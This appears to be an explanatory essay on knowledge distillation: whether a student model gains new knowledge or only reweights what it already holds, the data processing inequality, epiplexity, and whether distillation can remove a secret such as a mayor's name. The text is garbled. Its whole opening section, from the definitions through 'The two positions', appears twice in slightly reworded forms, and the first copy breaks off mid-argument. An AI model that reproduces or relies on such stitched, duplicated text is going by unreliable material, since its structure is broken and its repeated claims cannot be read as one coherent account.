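# Does distillation add knowledge to a model or reweight what is there, and can it remove information?

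## What distillation is and what "adding knowledge" can mean

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to save money, because a small student costs less to run than a large teacher and often performs nearly as well. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble (a group of models that predict jointly). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method and gave it the form most people still start from. Distillation is now routine. The Chinese company DeepSeek used text from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models of the Qwen and Llama families, and Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective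 Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, also list the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families as products of distillation.

Researchers disagree about whether distillation gives the student something new or mostly strengthens what it could already do. The answer affects whether a developer can justifiably claim, for example, that distillation removed a dangerous capability, added a useful one, or left nothing hidden. A fair part of the disagreement arises because researchers compare the student with different things.

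### Soft targets and temperature

A classifier or a language model ends its computation with a list of scores, one for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. Hinton and colleagues illustrate the point with a picture of a BMW, which a good model will rarely mistake for a garbage truck and far more rarely for a carrot. With made-up logits of 8, 2 and −2, the arithmetic goes like this:

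| Answer | Label | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 1 | 8 | 0.99748 | 0.9465 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 2 | 0.00247 | 0.0471 |
| Carrot | 0 | −2 | 0.00005 | 0.0064 |

The label only identifies the picture as a BMW. The teacher's probabilities, or soft targets, also rank the wrong answers, and that ranking reflects how the teacher generalises. At T = 1 the ranking hardly affects training. For example, a student could give BMW exactly the teacher's probability, 0.99748, and split the remainder evenly between truck and carrot. The student and teacher would then have the same loss on the label alone, because both give the right answer the same probability. The KL divergence between their distributions, a measure of how much they differ, is about 0.0015 at T = 1. With the same logits, it is about 0.019 at T = 2, some twelve times as much.

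The usual loss adds this divergence to the ordinary training signal. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, write it as a sum of two terms. With the correction for temperature that Hinton and colleagues recommend, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(y, q) + \lambda\, T^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

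where $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, $y$ is the true label, CE is the cross-entropy (the ordinary penalty for giving the true label a low probability), and $\lambda$ sets how much the teacher counts. The factor $T^2$ is there because a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the second term by roughly $1/T^2$. Developers can drop the first term altogether and distil on unlabelled inputs. When they keep it, the student has a source of information besides the teacher, which matters when someone reports that a student has overtaken its teacher.

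Hinton and colleagues measured how much information soft targets can carry on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller, unregularised one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The experimenters then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student's bias for that class came out far too low, but after they raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. (They chose the size of the correction by its effect on the test set, so this figure is slightly inflated.) Since the student had never been trained on an image of a 3, what it learned about 3s must have come from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

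That is direct evidence of transfer, but transfer isn't always why a model scores better after distillation. Fang and colleagues give two explanations of why soft targets help: they carry extra information about wrong answers, and they act as regularisation, discouraging overconfidence whatever they contain. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, separated the two by replacing the teacher with a target that gives every class the same probability and so contains no knowledge. Across more than 4,000 trained models, this control often produced the largest gains in accuracy. They did find transfer in some settings, and there the student picked up the teacher's mistakes disproportionately. Their models were image and audio classifiers and very small language models, so the balance may well differ for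 large language models.

### What the student sees

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In logit distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities at each step. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold.

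Sequence distillation needs only the teacher's text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced it for machine translation. A trained teacher translates the whole training set, and the student trains on those translations in place of the original ones. The student trains on one output per input, rather than the teacher's distribution over a vast number of possible outputs. In the paper's German–English experiments, that one output had only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average, but the method still worked. DeepSeek used this kind of training for its distilled models, with about 800,000 responses from R1.

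In on-policy distillation, a newer variant of logit distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. This method usually also reverses the divergence to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, which weights errors by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself or an earlier copy of it. Some authors use the term more broadly for any teacher with the same architecture as the student. Such a student can end up better than its teacher, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* notes of the "born-again" networks of 2018. No larger model is involved, so the improvement does not come from superior knowledge stored in the teacher.

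### Where the student starts

The same teacher outputs can be used to train very different students. Some students start from randomly initialised weights, which inherit nothing from any earlier model, so whatever they know after training came from the distillation data or from labels added to that data.

A student can also start as the teacher's own base model. A developer fine-tunes a copy of a model, then distils the copy into the original. The student already holds most of what the teacher holds, so the main interest is in what fine-tuning changed.

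The third case, in which the student is a different pretrained model, is common in practice and the hardest to interpret. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model trained for mathematics, the student had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, presumably including much of what R1 was trained on. If the student solves a new kind of problem after distillation, it may have learned the method from R1, or it may already have been able to use the method but seldom did. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, point out that pretraining corpora are too vast for anyone to audit what knowledge a model already has, so they built an artificial world.

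### Added, compared with what?

In an invented example, the village of Tarnwick elected a beekeeper named Ilse Marrow as mayor in 1987. The teacher's training data included a local newspaper story about the election, and the teacher can answer questions about it. The student's training data did not mention Tarnwick. A developer distils the teacher into the student, using prompts that include questions about village politics, and afterwards the student also names Ilse Marrow when asked who was elected.

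The student has gained a fact it lacked before distillation, but it has gained nothing relative to the teacher, which could already name the mayor. It has also gained nothing relative to the teacher's training data, though these last two comparisons can give different results. For example, another page of the newspaper might have reported that the mayor of Tarnwick opened the new bridge in 1988, and the teacher might never have learned to connect the two reports. If a student then names Ilse Marrow as the person who opened the bridge, its answer goes beyond what the teacher would output but stays within what the newspaper implied.

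Suppose instead that the student had also been trained on the newspaper, but so early in its training that it gave the right name only once in fifty attempts. After distillation, it gives the name nearly every time. A test that allows one attempt per question would show about the same improvement as before, but here the student could already produce the name, and distillation made it more likely to do so. "Reweighting" is the natural word for this, and only a comparison with the student's earlier state can reveal it.

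Whether distillation added knowledge in a given run can therefore depend on the baseline, and a claim that names no baseline can't really be checked. Comparing the student with its teacher also shows losses. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can keep the teacher's headline score but lose capabilities that the score hardly measures, such as the ability to judge its own uncertainty well.

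It also matters whether distillation is supposed to have added knowledge, an ability or a disposition. Knowledge here means a stored association that the model could not have worked out, such as a mayor's name. An ability is a procedure the model can apply to inputs it has never seen, such as long division. A disposition is a tendency to respond one way when the model could respond in several, such as refusing questions about mayors.

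### The two positions

The argument that distillation adds something to a model is that some students can afterwards do things they could not do before, even in repeated attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes this argument for reasoning. It reports that reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the base model, whereas distillation takes the student past them by introducing new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher. The clearest evidence for facts comes from Tang and Yang, who used tables of random digits as artificial facts. No rule connects the entries, so a student can neither already know nor work out a table that was missing from its training. Before distillation, their student scored close to zero on such tables. After distillation from a teacher that knew them, with the divergence in its ordinary direction, one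 student model (Gemma-2-2B) answered 94.1% of the questions correctly and another (Qwen3-4B) 54.1%.

The best argument that distillation reweights what is already there is that a student can improve about as much without the teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with on-policy distillation. They then removed the teacher and instead applied a fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens in the student's own text to which the student had given the lowest probability. Scores rose about as much. An improvement that doesn't require a teacher is poor evidence that the teacher's knowledge was transferred. The student could already produce good solutions and needed to stray from them less often.

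I don't think these results contradict each other.

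## What distillation is and what "adding knowledge" can mean

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to save money, because large models are expensive to run and a small model trained on a large one's outputs often performs nearly as well. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble (a group of models that predict jointly). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the method and gave it the form most people still start from. Distillation is now routine. The Chinese company DeepSeek used text from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models of the Qwen and Llama families, and *Selective Transfer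 through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) lists the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families as also distilled.

Researchers disagree about what the student gains from distillation. Some hold that it adds something the student did not have, while others hold that it mostly strengthens what the student could already do. The answer affects whether a developer can claim that distillation removed a dangerous capability, added a useful one, or left nothing hidden. A fair part of the disagreement arises because people compare the student with different things.

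### Soft targets and temperature

A classifier or a language model ends its computation with a list of scores, one for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. Hinton and colleagues illustrate the point with a picture of a BMW, which a good model will rarely mistake for a garbage truck and far more rarely for a carrot. With made-up logits of 8, 2 and −2, the arithmetic goes like this:

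| Answer | Label | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 1 | 8 | 0.99748 | 0.9465 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 2 | 0.00247 | 0.0471 |
| Carrot | 0 | −2 | 0.00005 | 0.0064 |

The label gives only the right answer, BMW. The teacher's probabilities, or soft targets, also rank the wrong answers, and that ranking reflects how the teacher generalises. At T = 1 the ranking hardly affects training. For example, a student could give BMW exactly the teacher's 0.99748 and split the remainder evenly between truck and carrot. This student and the teacher would have the same loss on the label, because both give BMW the same probability. The KL divergence between them, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is about 0.0015 at T = 1. At T = 2 the same logits give about 0.019, roughly twelve times as much.

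The usual loss adds this divergence to the ordinary training signal. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, write it as a sum of two terms. With the correction for temperature that Hinton and colleagues recommend, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(y, q) + \lambda\, T^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

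where $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, $y$ is the true label, CE is the cross-entropy (the ordinary penalty for giving the true label a low probability), and $\lambda$ sets how much the teacher counts. The factor $T^2$ is there because a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the second term by roughly $1/T^2$. Developers can drop the first term altogether and distil on unlabelled inputs. When they keep it, the student has a source of information besides the teacher, which matters when someone reports that a student has overtaken its teacher.

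Hinton and colleagues tested how much information soft targets can carry on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller, unregularised one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised its bias for that class, which had come out far too low. They chose the size of this correction by its effect on the test set, which inflates the result a little. The student's ability to recognise 3s must have come from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

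That is direct evidence of transfer, but a better score after distillation doesn't always have this cause. Fang and colleagues give two explanations of why soft targets help: they carry extra information about wrong answers, and they act as regularisation, giving the student a smoother training signal and improving its calibration. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, separated the two by replacing the teacher with a target that gives every class the same probability and so contains no knowledge. Across more than 4,000 trained models, this control often produced the largest gains in accuracy. They did find real transfer in some settings, where the student picked up the teacher's mistakes disproportionately. Their models were image and audio classifiers and very small language models, so the balance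 may well differ for large language models.

### What the student sees

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In logit distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities at each step. This requires access to those probabilities, which companies that sell the use of a model often withhold.

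Sequence distillation needs only the teacher's text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced it for machine translation. A trained teacher translates the whole training set, and the student trains on those translations as if they were the original data. For each source sentence, the student sees only one of the many translations to which the teacher assigns probability. In the paper's German–English experiments, the single best translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average, but the method still worked. DeepSeek's distilled models were trained this way on as many as 800,000 responses from R1, according to *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025).

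In on-policy distillation, a newer variant of logit distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. This method usually also reverses the divergence to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, which weights errors by the student's own probabilities.

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself or an earlier copy of it. Some papers also use the term for any teacher with the same architecture as the student. Such a student can end up better than its teacher, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* notes of the "born-again" networks of 2018. No larger model is involved, so superior knowledge in the teacher can't explain the improvement.

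### Where the student starts

The same teacher outputs can be used to train very different students. Some students start from randomly initialised weights and inherit nothing from any earlier model, so everything they learn comes from the distillation data or from labels added to that data.

A student can also start as the teacher's own base model. A developer fine-tunes a copy of a model, then distils the copy into the original. The student already holds most of what the teacher holds, so the main interest is in what fine-tuning changed.

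The remaining case, in which the student is a different pretrained model, is common in practice and the hardest to interpret. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model trained for mathematics, the student had already been trained on a large amount of text, much of it presumably the same text used to train R1. If the student solves a new kind of problem afterwards, it may have learned the method from R1, or it may already have been able to use the method but seldom did. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, point out that pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to audit what a model has already learned, so they built an artificial world to avoid this problem.

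### Added, compared with what?

In an invented example, the village of Tarnwick elected a beekeeper named Ilse Marrow as its mayor in 1987. The teacher's training data included a local newspaper story about the election, and the teacher can answer questions about it. The student's training data never mentioned Tarnwick. A developer then distils the teacher into the student, using prompts that include questions about village politics. Afterwards, the student also names Ilse Marrow as the mayor elected in Tarnwick.

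Distillation has given the student a fact it lacked before, the mayor's name. The student has gained nothing compared with the teacher, which could already give the name, or with the teacher's training data, which contained it. These last two comparisons can give different results. For example, another page of the newspaper might have reported that the mayor elected in 1987 later opened the new bridge, and the teacher might never have connected the two reports. A student that names Ilse Marrow as the person who opened the bridge would then go beyond its teacher but not beyond what the newspaper implied.

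In a different case, the student was also trained on the newspaper, but it gave the right name only once in fifty attempts before distillation and gives it nearly every time afterward. A test that allows one attempt per question would show much the same improvement as in the previous case. But the student could already produce the name, and distillation made it more probable. "Reweighting" is the natural word for this, and only a comparison with the student's earlier state can reveal it.

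So whether a distillation run adds knowledge can depend on the baseline, and nobody can really check a claim without a stated baseline. Comparing the student with the teacher also shows losses. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can keep the teacher's headline score but lose capabilities that the score hardly measures, such as estimating its own uncertainty reliably.

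It also matters whether the developer claims to have added or removed knowledge, an ability or a disposition. Knowledge here means a stored association that the model could not have worked out, like the mayor's name. An ability is a procedure that the model can apply to inputs it has never seen, like long division. A disposition is a tendency of the model to respond one way when it could respond in several, like refusing questions about mayors.

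### The two positions

The argument that distillation adds something rests on students that can afterwards do what they could not do before, even with many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues this for reasoning. It finds that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, stays within what the base model could already do, whereas distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher and extends what the student can do. The cleanest evidence for facts comes from Tang and Yang's artificial world, where each fact is a table of random digits. No rule connects the entries, so a student that hasn't learned a table can neither work it out nor already hold it in some dormant form. Their students scored close to zero on tables missing from their training. After distillation from a teacher that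 knew those tables, with the divergence in its ordinary direction, one student (Gemma-2-2B) answered 94.1% of the questions correctly and another (Qwen3-4B) 54.1%.

The best argument on the other side is that the student can make a similar gain without a teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with on-policy distillation. They then dropped the teacher and instead penalised, by a fixed amount, the 20% of tokens in the student's own text to which it had given the lowest probability. The scores rose about as much. If the improvement needs no teacher, it is poor evidence that the teacher passed on any knowledge. On this view, the student could already produce good solutions, and training only made it stray from them less often.

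These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Ding and Zhang's student could already solve some of the problems some of the time, so distillation could strengthen an existing ability, but a student has no prior knowledge of random tables to strengthen. The direction of the divergence also matters. With the reversed form that on-policy distillation normally uses, Tang and Yang's students averaged only 13.1% on the missing facts. They did learn a new skill, combining familiar tables in branching calculations, and scored 79.1% on it, against 0.7% after distillation from a teacher that lacked the skill.

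Kim and colleagues make almost the opposite distinction. In their experiments, distillation widened the range of problems a student could solve only when it brought new knowledge. Distilling reasoning patterns alone made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve. But they restricted the reasoning-pattern training to questions the student could answer at least once in 256 attempts, which left less chance of seeing any other effect. They also inferred the "new knowledge" from the size of DeepSeek's training set, without measuring it.

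A developer's claim to have removed information depends heavily on whether distillation added knowledge to the student or reweighted what was already there. A student with fresh weights can learn the name of Tarnwick's mayor, Ilse Marrow, only from the distillation data, so it is unlikely to learn the name if the teacher's outputs never reveal it (though some traits do pass through text with no visible connection to them, an effect known as subliminal learning). If the student was pretrained on the newspaper, distillation may only have lowered the probability of the name. Even if the student no longer mentions her, its weights may still contain the fact.

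Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of its parameters. This definition works well for compressing a model but is inadequate for removal, because two students can match the same teacher's outputs almost perfectly and still differ in how quickly a little further training restores an unwanted capability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* when they compared a student that started from fresh weights with one that started from a model that once had the capability.

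## Can a student hold information its teacher lacked?

If a student starts from fresh weights and learns only from its teacher's outputs, it cannot hold more information about the teacher's training data than those outputs carry. This is a theorem, but most distillation in practice breaks at least one of its strict conditions. The theorem also uses "information" in a narrow sense that excludes part of what people usually mean by learning.

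### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the number of bits by which knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$, on average. It is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ are independent, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other. Let $D$ be the teacher's training data, $Y$ the teacher's outputs along with the prompts it answered, and $S$ the student after training. Distillation then forms a chain:

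$$D \to \text{teacher} \to Y \to S$$

The student never sees $D$ or the teacher's weights, so anything it learns about $D$ has to come through $Y$. If the prompts and the student's starting weights are independent of $D$, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(D;S) \le I(D;Y) \le I(D;\text{teacher})$$

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, prove it in a few lines. Applied to distillation, their proof splits what $Y$ and $S$ jointly reveal about $D$ in two ways:

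$$I(D;Y) + I(D;S \mid Y) = I(D;S) + I(D;Y \mid S)$$

The term $I(D;S \mid Y)$ is the information about $D$ that the student could add for someone who already had $Y$. It is zero in the chain above. Since $I(D;Y \mid S)$ can't be negative, $I(D;S)$ can't exceed $I(D;Y)$. The same argument applied one link earlier gives the other half of the inequality.

Training also involves chance, for example in the starting weights, the order of the examples and the sampling of the teacher's text. Li and colleagues point out that this randomness does not raise the limit, because it carries no information about the source. Asking the teacher more questions doesn't help indefinitely either. *FADRM* (2025), a paper on condensing an image collection into a few synthetic pictures, applies the inequality to pictures generated from a trained model and finds that each can carry at most the information in the model.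 It then adds up the limits for all the pictures, but this total is higher than necessary. The pictures all come from the same model, so the whole set can't carry more information than that model holds.

### A thousand random facts

Suppose $D$ contains 1,000 random facts, each equally likely to take any of 1,024 values. Each fact carries 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The teacher has memorised all of them, so it holds 10,000 bits. Its outputs reveal 300 of the facts and nothing about the other 700. The student can hold at most 3,000 bits about the facts, however large it is and however long it trains.

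The student can still guess. With one guess for each of the 700 missing facts, it will get 0.7 of them right on average. With 50 different guesses for each, it will hit about 34, and it holds no more information than before. (This is one reason why tests that allow repeated attempts need a baseline for chance.)

The limit applies to the total number of bits, which can be spread across partly known facts. The teacher's outputs might instead leak 3 bits about each of the 1,000 facts, narrowing each from 1,024 possible values to 128. A student that absorbed all of this would get about 8 facts right on the first attempt, compared with about 1 by pure guessing. This student holds 3,000 bits, as many as a student that knows 300 facts perfectly, though a developer might conclude from its score that it knows almost nothing.

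A student can also score higher than its teacher without holding more information, so a higher score does not contradict the inequality. Suppose the teacher gives the right value for some fact 40% of the time and spreads the rest of its answers over many wrong values. A student trained on a large sample of these answers can learn to give the most common one every time. Its accuracy on that fact is then 100%, compared with the teacher's 40%, but it holds no information about $D$ that the teacher lacked.

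### When the conditions fail

The condition that fails most often is the one on starting weights. A pretrained student may already hold some of $D$, and its starting weights, $S_0$, then add to the ceiling:

$$I(D;S) \le I(D;S_0) + I(D;Y \mid S_0)$$

If the student in the example already held 200 of the 1,000 facts, and 50 of these were among the 300 that the teacher revealed, the most the student can hold after distillation rises from 300 facts to 450.

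Prompts can also carry information. "Why did the voters of Tarnwick choose Ilse Marrow?" reveals the mayor's name even if the teacher replies that it doesn't know. Developers often take their prompts from the teacher's training data, as Kim and Rush did. True labels in the loss also pass information from $D$ to the student without going through the teacher.

A student with several teachers can learn at most what they hold jointly, which can be more than any one of them holds. If one teacher had read only about who won the election in Tarnwick, and another only that the winner opened the bridge, a student of both could name the person who opened it, though neither teacher could.

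The remaining exception is a checker that decides which outputs the student trains on, such as a program that runs the teacher's code or compares its answers with a key. Suppose that the teacher has forgotten one of the 10-bit facts and guesses at random, and that the checker lets only the right value through. It takes 1,024 guesses on average before one passes, and the student then trains on a correct answer. All 10 bits came from the checker. A single verdict carries very little, about 0.011 bits for the first guess, because it is nearly always "wrong". If $C$ stands for the checker's verdicts, the ceiling becomes

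$$I(D;S) \le I(D;Y) + I(D;C \mid Y)$$

Li and colleagues base their account of synthetic data on a formula of this kind. They call a training loop open if an outside signal adds information about the task, and closed if the model only recycles its own outputs. The loop is open when a model trains on its own answers after a checker has filtered them. Self-distillation without an outside signal is closed, so each round can at best preserve what the model knew about the task.

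Li and colleagues also report a case from their own work, without figures. They took a model that judged whether responses met certain requirements and repeatedly trained it on its own earlier judgments. The responses stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. They present this as what the inequality predicts. I think that would be too strong on its own, but the paper uses softer wording elsewhere.

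The inequality rules out a gain in information about the task. It does not imply that the judge must change, or that any change must make it stricter rather than more lenient. According to the paper, a closed loop could in principle preserve everything.

### Information and computation

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is an awkward case for this way of counting information. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, but the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human. By Shannon's measure, which the inequality uses, the network has learned almost nothing, because everything in it follows from the rules, the algorithm and some random numbers.

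In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in any position from the rules, so it would learn nothing new from the trained network. Real learners can't do this, so they can learn from the result of a long computation even when they know exactly how it was set up.

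Pseudorandom number generators show the same gap. A generator might stretch a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon information in the output is still 128 bits, since the seed determines the whole output. But if the generator is good, no program that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the output from a million coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such programs, a generator that turns $k$ bits into $n$ adds nearly $n-k$ bits of unpredictability. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

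Unpredictability is not what a student needs to learn, so Finzi and colleagues divide the information in a dataset into a random part and a structural part. They consider every program that can both generate data of the given kind and calculate the probability of any particular sample, within a fixed time limit. Among these they choose the program $P$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

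Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data $X$ given the program. For the best program, the length is the epiplexity of the data and the other term is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity therefore measures the structure worth describing for a learner with that time limit, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that learner.

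A million coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any longer one. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator. An endless repetition of 01 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues estimate that over 99% of the information in CIFAR-5M, a dataset of small images, is random, mostly the exact values of individual pixels.

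### Measuring epiplexity by distillation

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of various sizes and estimate how many bits it takes to describe each trained network. In the easy method, they record the loss on each new batch of data before the network trains on it, then take the area between this loss curve and the final loss. The area is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls almost at once. It is large when the loss declines slowly over a long period. The method isn't rigorous, as they acknowledge, because it subtracts one upper bound from another.

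Their stricter method relies on distillation, and Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *Requential Coding*. A sender and a receiver hold identical copies of an untrained student and share a random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of samples from the student. The sender also has a teacher, usually a network that is still being trained on real data. At each step, the sender picks a sample from the list so that the choice follows the teacher's probabilities, and sends only that sample's number. Both copies of the student train on the sample, and the process repeats. At the end, the receiver has the trained student without ever having had the teacher.

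Transmitting each number costs roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher and the student at that step. Where the two agree, almost any sample will do and the message is short. Over $M$ steps the description of the student comes to about

$$\sum_{i=0}^{M-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

bits, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and the student's distributions at step $i$. In practice, the experimenters skip the transmission, which would take far too long. They sample directly from the teacher and add up the divergences.

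Qiu and colleagues tested the method on networks with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. It used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than an older method, which has to encode the training data exactly. For language models with the usual balance of size and training data, the description came to nearly 1 bit per parameter.

This sum also limits what a fresh student can hold about its teacher's training data. The messages and the seed are enough to rebuild the student, and the seed is independent of $D$, so the student can't on average hold more bits about $D$ than the messages contain. The limit is far too loose to show that a particular secret is missing. At 1 bit per parameter, a student with 100 million parameters has room for 100 million bits, and all 1,000 facts in the earlier example take up only 10,000 bits. The sum also never goes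 down. Qiu and colleagues note that it still counts what the student learned early and later forgot, and that it describes the student rather than the teacher.

### Structure from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to show computation producing information. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that sets a cell's next value from the current values of that cell and its two neighbours. The researchers ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They measured the results on a dataset of 100 million tokens.

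| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Medium | High |

Under all three rules, the starting row determines the last row, so the last row adds zero bits by Shannon's measure. But the models learned rule 15 quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 with more computation.

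In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only 4 steps on rows of 32 cells, and hid the first $h$ cells of the starting row from the model, with $h$ between 0 and 5. Hiding 5 cells leaves 32 possible starting rows. The program that generates the data applies the rule and deletes the cells. It never infers the hidden cells, but a model has to infer them from the part of the result it has already seen to predict the rest well. The loss fell to $h$ bits, the lowest value possible, but the computation this took grew exponentially with $h$, which is consistent with a model that tries all the possible starting rows and discards those that don't fit. Measured epiplexity also rose with $h$.

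These experiments support the claim that a learner can end up with more structure than its data source contained, but the mathematical results are weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with unbounded epiplexity exist, but the amount they guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the data's size. They think a short program can likely produce data with far more epiplexity than its own length, but they don't prove it. The two main papers share three authors, so the estimates aren't yet independent confirmation.

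Epiplexity also depends heavily on the observer. When Finzi and colleagues let some models write out intermediate rows for rule 54, these models overtook the others above a certain amount of computation, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. This probably happened because they had learned to apply the simple rule step by step and no longer needed a large stock of shortcuts. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, adds that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's source code.

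Epiplexity counts structure regardless of what it is for, so, as Finzi and colleagues stress, a high value does not guarantee that what a model learned will be useful elsewhere. They trained models on chess games written either with the moves first or with the final position first. The position-first version had higher epiplexity. After further training, models trained on it were clearly better than the moves-first models at judging which player had the better position, but about equally good at chess puzzles.

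### What this means for removal

None of this weakens the inequality where random facts are concerned. Computation can produce chess strategy from the rules of chess, but it can't produce the name of Tarnwick's mayor from text that has no connection with her. Let $K$ be a secret of this kind. If $Y$ is independent of $K$, and the student starts from fresh weights, then

$$I(K;S) \le I(K;Y) = 0$$

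The student cannot hold a secret its teacher lacked. Nor can anyone extract the secret from the student's weights by prompting or further training, unless they bring in information about it from elsewhere, because processing the student further cannot by itself add that information.

Showing that training data is independent of a secret is much harder than showing that a name is absent from the text. The safest way is to use a teacher that never saw the secret, with prompts and filters that don't depend on it either. A teacher that knows the secret may still reveal it without stating it. Suppose a developer trains the teacher to refuse any question about the mayor, then asks it about 1,024 villagers, one of whom is Ilse Marrow. If it refuses only the question about her, the pattern of refusals identifies her as the mayor and carries the full 10 bits, even though the teacher never states it.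 A filter that deletes every answer mentioning her can leave an equally revealing gap. With logit distillation, the teacher's probabilities may also leak facts that its text omits.

Limits on computation can help the developer here. If the outputs contain the secret only in a strongly encrypted form, they may contain all of it by Shannon's measure, but no student could realistically decode it. The inequality then overstates what the student can learn, which is safer than understating it.

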